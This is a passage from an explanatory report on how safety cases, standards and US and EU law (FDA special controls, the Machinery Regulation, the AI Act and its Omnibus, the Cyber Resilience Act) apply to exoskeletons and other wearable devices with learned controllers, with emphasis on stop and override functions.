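The TS 22440 series is meant to turn this material into requirements. BSI says the project is needed because existing general standards don't comprehensively address AI in safety-critical systems, which makes AI difficult for industries to adopt. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project record from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 will set requirements for all three uses of AI and be used alongside the existing functional safety standards. Part 2 will contain guidance, and Part 3 will contain examples.

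There is no record that any of the three parts has been published. The *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, September 2025) scheduled votes on the committee draft and the draft specification within 12 months and publication within 36. Voting on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on April 11, 2026, according to a project record for ISO/IEC. DIN lists Parts 1 and 2 as projects. After the series is published, the committee plans to discuss a second edition and might turn it into a full international standard. A separate group is examining whether health care needs its own requirements.

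The new edition of IEC 61508 won't fill the gap in the meantime. IEC says the edition's scope clarifies the position of AI, but the related requirements stay within the hazard and risk analysis and otherwise refer to outside guidance. A manufacturer that wants to use a learned component in a disable function today has to build most of the assurance argument itself.

### A safety case for one claim

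A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It can combine evidence that can't be measured on one scale, such as failure rates, user trials and security tests. Its author breaks a claim into sub-claims, gives evidence for each and looks for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt some part of the argument.

An imaginary walking exoskeleton for people with paralyzed legs has the delayed stop described earlier, which seats the user before a timer cuts the power. A trained companion stays beside the user. The manufacturer claims that "the device can be disabled at any time without serious injury".

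| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt most likely to defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can always give the command | Timed trials with users who have weak hands, and with companions | The user faints while the companion is out of reach |
| The command always takes effect | Failure rates, common-cause analysis, daily test records | The same software bug affects both channels |
| The stop doesn't injure the user | Stops at every point of a step, with force measurements and test dummies | The user is on stairs, where there is nowhere to sit |
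| Nobody can block the stop, and neither can the learned controller | A review of every route to the stop's settings, and attempts to break in | An update for the walking controller can also change the timer |
| All of this stays true as the device changes | Repeated tests after updates, inspection of worn parts, injury reports | A retrained controller walks faster, so stops begin from positions nobody tested |

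The failure rate is the most precise number in the case, but it supports only the sub-claim that the disable command takes effect. An exoskeleton with a failure rate of 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ can still endanger its user if it responds to the button by sitting him down on a staircase.

The doubt about stairs is the one most likely to defeat the whole claim. More testing on level ground would not resolve it, so the manufacturer has to change the device or the claim. It could forbid use on stairs, or have the device lock both legs there until the companion has a firm hold, though the locking would need its own evidence. Without such a change, the manufacturer can defend only the claim that a trained companion can disable the device on level ground without serious injury to the user.

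*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe a conclusion is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the support for it. A test in which the dummy's hip breaks rebuts the sub-claim that stopping causes no injury. Learning that every human trial used an overhead harness undercuts the support those trials give the sub-claim. Undercutting defeaters are easier to miss because nothing has visibly gone wrong.

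A manufacturer would need about 300 stops without an injury to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of similar stops cause one. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) gives the example of someone who calls a drone safe because its last 100 flights went well. By the same arithmetic, that record is compatible with problems on as many as 3% of flights. The paper also gives the example of someone who assumes that a drone with rotors will complete a mission because one with fixed wings did. A manufacturer would make the same mistake by citing Levio's emergency stop as evidence for an exoskeleton that paralyzed people use.

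### Confirmation bias, and the reply to it

Whoever writes a safety case usually wants the device approved, and may look harder for supporting evidence than for problems. The best-known example is a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that its safety case had missed the key dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool". *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes his verdict and lists confirmation bias among the objections of Nancy Leveson, an MIT safety engineer and probably the most prominent critic of safety cases.

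Chris Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. He adds that medical devices increasingly need safety cases to be certified.

Supporters of safety cases largely accept that confirmation bias is a problem. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) calls it a natural concern, because the people involved are building a case in support of the system. Outside reviewers help, but they tend to arrive late, when changing the design is expensive. The paper therefore recommends that developers search for defeaters throughout and document the search, as they already do with hazards. They can also write a countercase, which argues for the opposite of the main claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) similarly describes building a safety case as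 motivated reasoning and relies on a systematic search for defeaters to correct it.

The countercase for the exoskeleton would be that there is some moment when disabling it would seriously injure the user. An engineer assigned to write it would probably think of stairs within minutes, while a colleague collecting evidence for the original claim might test on level ground for months. The method is therefore worth the modest extra work. But it can become a formality too if the same team writes both cases and makes the countercase easy to refute, so someone whose job doesn't depend on the product's approval should write the countercase.

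Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, reject some of the criticism, including the premise that developers always write the case at the end. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk, but point out that people could ask the same questions about the value of any safety activity. That is a fair objection to singling out safety cases, but it isn't evidence that they work. The engineer on the mailing list reports seeing no systematic bias among assessors who use them. His impression carries some weight, but assessors who shared a bias would have trouble noticing it in each other.

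An experiment could provide better evidence. Researchers could plant known flaws in realistic safety cases, such as a shared power supply or a missing test on stairs, and give the cases to teams of reviewers. Half the teams would check the argument in the usual way and half would write a countercase. Comparing the share of planted flaws each group found would indicate how much writing a countercase helps.

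## What medical and machinery regulators require when the device contains AI

A manufacturer with a good safety case still has to satisfy the law, and which law applies depends mainly on what the device is for, as with the standards for exoskeletons. The European Union regulates an exoskeleton worn by a factory worker as machinery, while in the United States it falls mostly under general workplace safety law. Separate rules on AI and cybersecurity may also apply.

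### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

ISO and IEC cannot compel anyone to follow their standards. In the United States, FDA can recognize all or part of a standard and add it to a public database. A manufacturer can then declare that its device conforms to the standard, or use another method and justify it. FDA can also make a standard compulsory by writing it into its regulations. It did this with ISO 13485, the quality management standard for device companies, effective February 2, 2026.

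In the European Union, manufacturers can show compliance by following harmonized standards, which the European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a product meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers. For some products, a manufacturer that follows harmonized standards throughout can also assess the product itself instead of hiring an outside body. Late standards cause difficulty because a law can take effect before anyone has agreed how to show compliance.

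### FDA's rules for powered exoskeletons

FDA places exoskeletons for paralyzed or weakened limbs in class II, the middle of its three risk classes. A manufacturer must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market and meets the "special controls" listed in 21 CFR 890.3480. Innolitics' *Atalante X*, a copy of FDA's clearance record for the Wandercraft exoskeleton, reproduces the list.

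The special controls require manufacturers to verify and validate manual override controls "if present". A manufacturer can therefore leave out an override that would do more harm than good, such as a switch that cuts the power while a paralyzed user is standing, but can also leave out a useful one. For safe failure, manufacturers must test the device's safeguards under worst-case conditions and again after heavy wear, but the rules don't specify what the safeguards should do. The special controls also require a training program that teaches the clinician, the user and the companion to use every safety feature and recognize safe surroundings. They contain no specific rule on software updates.

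In December 2023, FDA cleared the Atalante X for use under a trained operator in rehabilitation institutions, but not for climbing stairs. Because the clearance excludes stairs, doubts about safety on them do not defeat the safety claim, as they would a broader one. Wandercraft's evidence included two studies with 21 patients who had spinal cord injuries, and records of ordinary clinical use by 481 patients. Forty of the 481 had such injuries, and they completed 560 sessions. The summary reports 24 adverse events, mostly minor skin damage and none serious. However, 560 sessions without a serious event are still compatible with a rate as high as about one in 190 sessions. Sixteen months after the clearance, Wandercraft began its recall over sideways falls.

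### Cybersecurity and updates in the United States

Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets cybersecurity duties for devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. It has applied to marketing applications submitted since March 29, 2023. Under FDA's guidance on the law, which the agency expanded in June 2025, a device with Bluetooth or a USB port counts as able to connect to the internet.

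Manufacturers have to list the device's software components and plan how they will find and fix vulnerabilities. They must supply updates on a regular cycle for known unacceptable vulnerabilities, and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks. A manufacturer would have difficulty meeting this requirement if a new pump had the same weakness as the MiniMed models recalled in 2019, which Medtronic could not fix with an update. The law doesn't apply to older devices unless the manufacturer submits a new application.

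Section 524B doesn't require an override or a particular safe state. FDA's guidance recommends that a device protect its critical functions even after an attacker has compromised part of it, but manufacturers can take another approach.

Frequent updates to a learned controller are awkward because each retraining may change how it behaves. A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer agree on changes with FDA in advance. The plan describes the changes, the tests each new version must pass, and the effect on the device's risks and benefits. The manufacturer doesn't need a new application for a change the plan covers, but may need one for a change outside it. King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* reports that FDA finalized its guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk,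 2025) reports that FDA issued a further final version in August 2025.

For example, a plan might let a manufacturer retrain a walking controller on more patients, provided that the exoskeleton stays at or below its cleared speed of 2 km/h and passes every stop test again. A version that walked at 2.4 km/h would break the plan. Stopping it would mean absorbing 44% more energy, because the energy rises with the square of the speed. A plan whose only test was walking accuracy could allow this change. The plan controls what may change but doesn't itself require an override, so the manufacturer has to include the stop function in its tests.

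FDA released its broader guidance on AI in devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, as a draft in January 2025. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) says the draft covers the user interface, risks and data over the product's whole life. FDA put the final version on the lower-priority B-list of guidance it planned for 2026, and *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026) still treated it as a draft in May of that year. Even a final version would contain recommendations, so it could not require a manufacturer to provide an override.

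### European medical and machinery law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce, as far as possible, the risks that arise from a single fault. If a patient's safety depends on a battery, the device has to warn when the charge becomes critical. Closed-loop treatment systems are in class III, the strictest class. A notified body, an independent organization approved by a government, examines all but the lowest-risk devices and generally reviews significant changes to them. The regulation has no general requirement for a manual override.

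The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, is much more specific about stopping. After a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping. A lost wireless connection must not create a hazardous situation, and the control system must withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks. Neither the machine nor its operator may change settings or rules in a way that could be dangerous, even while the machine is learning. This resembles the separation of a learned controller from its safety limits, but here the law requires it.

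Machines whose behavior evolves must stay within a defined task and space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. The machine must also keep evidence of changes to its software. Manufacturers must enable a log of safety software versions, kept for five years after each upload, and a record of safety-related decisions, kept for one year. Both are only for demonstrating compliance to a national authority on request, and the provision gives an injured worker no right to see them.

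An immediate stop could drop a paralyzed user. The regulation also requires control systems to prevent hazardous situations, so a stop that first lowers the user into a chair should be acceptable. But the wording suits machines that people stand beside better than machines that hold people up.

A rehabilitation exoskeleton has moving parts and a motor, so it fits the definition of machinery as well as being a medical device. The Medical Device Regulation requires such a device to meet any relevant machinery requirements that are more specific than the medical ones. The Machinery Regulation does not apply where more specific EU law covers the same risk. The detailed machinery rules on stopping may therefore apply to rehabilitation exoskeletons through medical device law.

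The Machinery Regulation applies from January 20, 2027. *The new European Machinery Regulation*, from BAuA, Germany's federal institute for occupational safety, says there is no transition period. Any machine that reaches the market on or after that date must meet the new rules, even if the old directive applied the day before.

### Whether a finished network is "self-evolving"

Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves before selling them. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires a third party to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The regulation doesn't define that phrase, and most neural networks in products stop learning before sale.

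Intertek (2025) argues that these networks count too, because training is a form of evolution and makes their behavior hard to predict. Intertek sells certification, so it would gain work from this interpretation. But the regulation also requires manufacturers to consider hazards that could arise later from the "intended evolution" of the machine's behavior, which suggests that it means machines that change after sale.

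Intertek's argument is better supported by safety concerns than by the wording of the rule. In the ankle exoskeleton study, the networks that made errors on shallow outdoor stairs had already finished training, so an outside assessor could be useful even when a network no longer learns.

The third-party requirement covers only learned components that perform a safety function. If a neural network controls when an exoskeleton's motors push and a simple fixed guard limits their force, the manufacturer can argue that the network has no safety function. The manufacturer can't argue this if the network also detects falls and triggers the stop. The rule gives manufacturers a financial reason to keep learned software out of the safety function.

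### What the AI Omnibus changed

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, sets duties for "high-risk" systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs third-party assessment. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can override their output, where appropriate, and interrupt them with a stop button or similar procedure that halts them in a safe state. This suits devices that constrain people well, because it allows a stop that doesn't cut the power.

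Human oversight works less well at home. A hospital that uses a high-risk AI system has to assign trained people to oversee it, but a private individual has no such duty. The manufacturer still has to build in the means of oversight, but the patient may be the only person there to use them.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the AI Omnibus, came into force on July 27, 2026. It left Article 14 unchanged but postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

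| Why the system is high-risk | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| It has a listed use, such as certain kinds of law enforcement | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| It is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

Medical devices stay in Section A of Annex I of the AI Act, so their manufacturers will have to comply with both the AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation. The European Commission has until August 2, 2027 to specify which AI Act duties it can limit because product law already gives equal protection. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would move medical devices out of Section A.

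The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B, where most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French workplace-risk organization EUROGIP, says the aim is to reorganize the duties, not remove them, but that the effect depends on what the Commission writes. Until then, machinery that uses machine learning has to meet the Machinery Regulation's rules on stopping and self-evolving behavior. The regulation does not yet have an equivalent of the AI Act's duty to help overseers understand an AI system's limits.

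Under the Omnibus, AI that only assists users or improves performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid the rules by calling a learned walking controller "user assistance" if a mistake could make the patient fall.

Under the second change, a manufacturer that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the new date can keep selling identical units without meeting the high-risk duties. A significant design change ends this exemption. The manufacturer of an exoskeleton launched in July 2028 could therefore avoid Article 14 for years, and would have a reason to delay major improvements, including those that would make the device safer. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2, 2030.

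### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with software and a data connection. From December 11, 2027, manufacturers must design these products securely and supply security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. Since September 11, 2026, they have also had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting.

The Cyber Resilience Act exempts products under the Medical Device Regulation, which has its own, more general requirements for protection against unauthorized access. A rehabilitation exoskeleton therefore has no legally defined support period, unlike a factory exoskeleton, although a patient may depend on the device more than a worker does. For high-risk AI that the Cyber Resilience Act covers, the European Union accepts compliance with that act as compliance with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

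### One exoskeleton for patients and factory workers

Suppose a company sells a walking exoskeleton with a learned controller to rehabilitation clinics and, with different software settings, to factories whose workers carry heavy loads. The table compares the company's main duties.

| Duty | Clinic, US | Factory, US | Clinic, EU | Factory, EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment before sale | FDA clearance | None specific to exoskeletons | Notified body | Usually the manufacturer's own, unless a self-evolving component performs a safety function |
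| Stop or override | Test any override the device has | Employer's general duty to protect workers | Limit the risk from faults; allow a stop in a safe state from August 2028 | Unimpeded stop from January 2027; AI duties by August 2028 |
| Updates | Follow an agreed plan or apply again if the change is significant | No prior approval | Significant changes go to the notified body | Reassess safety and log new versions of safety software |
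| Cybersecurity | Section 524B | No equivalent federal product law | Medical Device Regulation | Machinery Regulation, then also the Cyber Resilience Act |

The company can use the same hazard analysis, attempts to break into the software and stop tests on dummies as a starting point for every column except the second, where no regulator asks to see them. Tests on people are harder to reuse, because a healthy worker may be able to step out of a fall that would break a paralyzed patient's leg.

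The two systems also treat planned updates differently. The FDA examines a change control plan before agreeing to it. The Machinery Regulation's definition of a "substantial modification" excludes changes that the manufacturer foresaw or planned, so planned retraining doesn't count, however much it changes the machine's gait. The manufacturer remains responsible for the result's safety, but there may be nobody outside the company who checks the plan.

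Sorting devices by intended use works poorly for a worker who wears the factory version while recovering from a stroke. His leg is weak, so he needs the protections of the medical version, but the manufacturer sold the device for healthy people. EU machinery law partly covers him because it requires manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. In the United States, his protection depends largely on his employer noticing the problem.

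Neither medical nor machinery rules set a maximum time for freeing a wearer who has fallen, or require the company to publish hours of use alongside injuries. They also don't specify who decides if the wearer wants to stop and the supervisor wants to continue. A patient can rely on medical law to refuse treatment, but a worker may have to rely on employment law and on physically being able to reach the stop button.

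### Devices that fit the rules badly

Court-ordered devices fall largely outside the product safety laws that protect people from physical injury. An ankle monitor has no medical purpose and no moving parts, so it is neither a medical device nor machinery. EU machinery rules also exclude machinery specially designed for police purposes. The Cyber Resilience Act should cover a connected monitor, and the AI Act may cover software that assesses whether the wearer is likely to offend again. Neither act guarantees that a doctor can remove the monitor quickly. The duty to allow this has to come from the contract, the court or national law.

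The regulatory gap for consumer wearables is mainly in the United States. A motorized hip belt for hikers needs no FDA clearance if the company makes no medical claims, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission generally acts only after a product is on sale. In Europe, the same belt would need a compliant stop function because the Machinery Regulation protects consumers as well as professional users.

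The Machinery Regulation requires that connecting a machine to another device, including a remote one, does not lead to a hazardous situation. An exoskeleton's manufacturer would therefore have to limit the commands the exoskeleton accepts from any general-purpose AI agent a user connects to it, including agents the manufacturer has never heard of. The manufacturer is also the company best able to build this safety filter.

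The agent's developer has fewer duties. The agent probably isn't high-risk under the AI Act if its developer never intended it to control medical devices or machinery. Someone who adapts a general system for a high-risk purpose can take on the developer's duties, but it would be unreasonable to expect a patient who connects an assistant to her pump to carry out a conformity assessment. Under the Omnibus, a developer that has clearly ruled out high-risk uses doesn't have to help whoever adapts the system. US law has a similar weakness, because the FDA regulates products by their intended use.

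When a manufacturer closes, there may be nobody left to perform its duties. IEEE Spectrum reported in 2022 that Second Sight, a US company, had stopped supporting its retinal implants after running into financial trouble, leaving hundreds of patients with devices that might be impossible to repair. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to keep technical documentation for at least ten years, and the Cyber Resilience Act requires a company that is closing to warn users and authorities. Because a warning doesn't get devices repaired, regulators could also require manufacturers to deposit their code, signing keys and repair instructions with a trustee, though someone would still need the money and skill to use them.

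### Whether the rules are too heavy or too thin

Manufacturers object most strongly to the timetable. In September 2025 several industry associations issued a *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), which warned that regulators and companies might interpret the new machinery requirements differently. The *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), from the European machine tool association CECIMO, asked for the cybersecurity provisions to take effect at the same time as the Cyber Resilience Act. The call said the relevant standards were expected only in late 2026, weeks before the deadline, and argued that two sets of dates could force companies to go through compliance twice.

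ETUC, the European trade union confederation, opposed delaying the regulation. It said industry also wanted to postpone independent assessment of AI systems until at least 24 months after the Commission finished the relevant part of its guide to the regulation. That postponement would have had no fixed end date. The Omnibus included neither delay, and in August EUROGIP still gave January 20, 2027 as the starting date.

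The manufacturers have a fair complaint about the standards, because a small company can't redesign a machine in a few weeks. Their case for delaying independent assessment is weaker, since if nobody agrees on what counts as "self-evolving", manufacturers who assess their own machines are likely to choose the interpretation that is cheapest to comply with. The Commission could help both sides by publishing a definition of the term first.

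Patients can reasonably think the rules protect them too little after the sale. In 2024 the company behind ReWalk refused to repair the exoskeleton of Michael Straight, a paralyzed former jockey, because it was more than five years old, then relented after publicity. FDA's special controls require durability testing and maintenance instructions, but they don't require a manufacturer to keep repairing a device for as long as someone needs it to walk.

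Safety researchers James and colleagues want a maximum emergency access time for implants, but none of the laws described here sets one. A limit would add another test to a long list, but unlike much of the paperwork, that test would directly measure whether an emergency crew can access a patient's device before the delay injures her.
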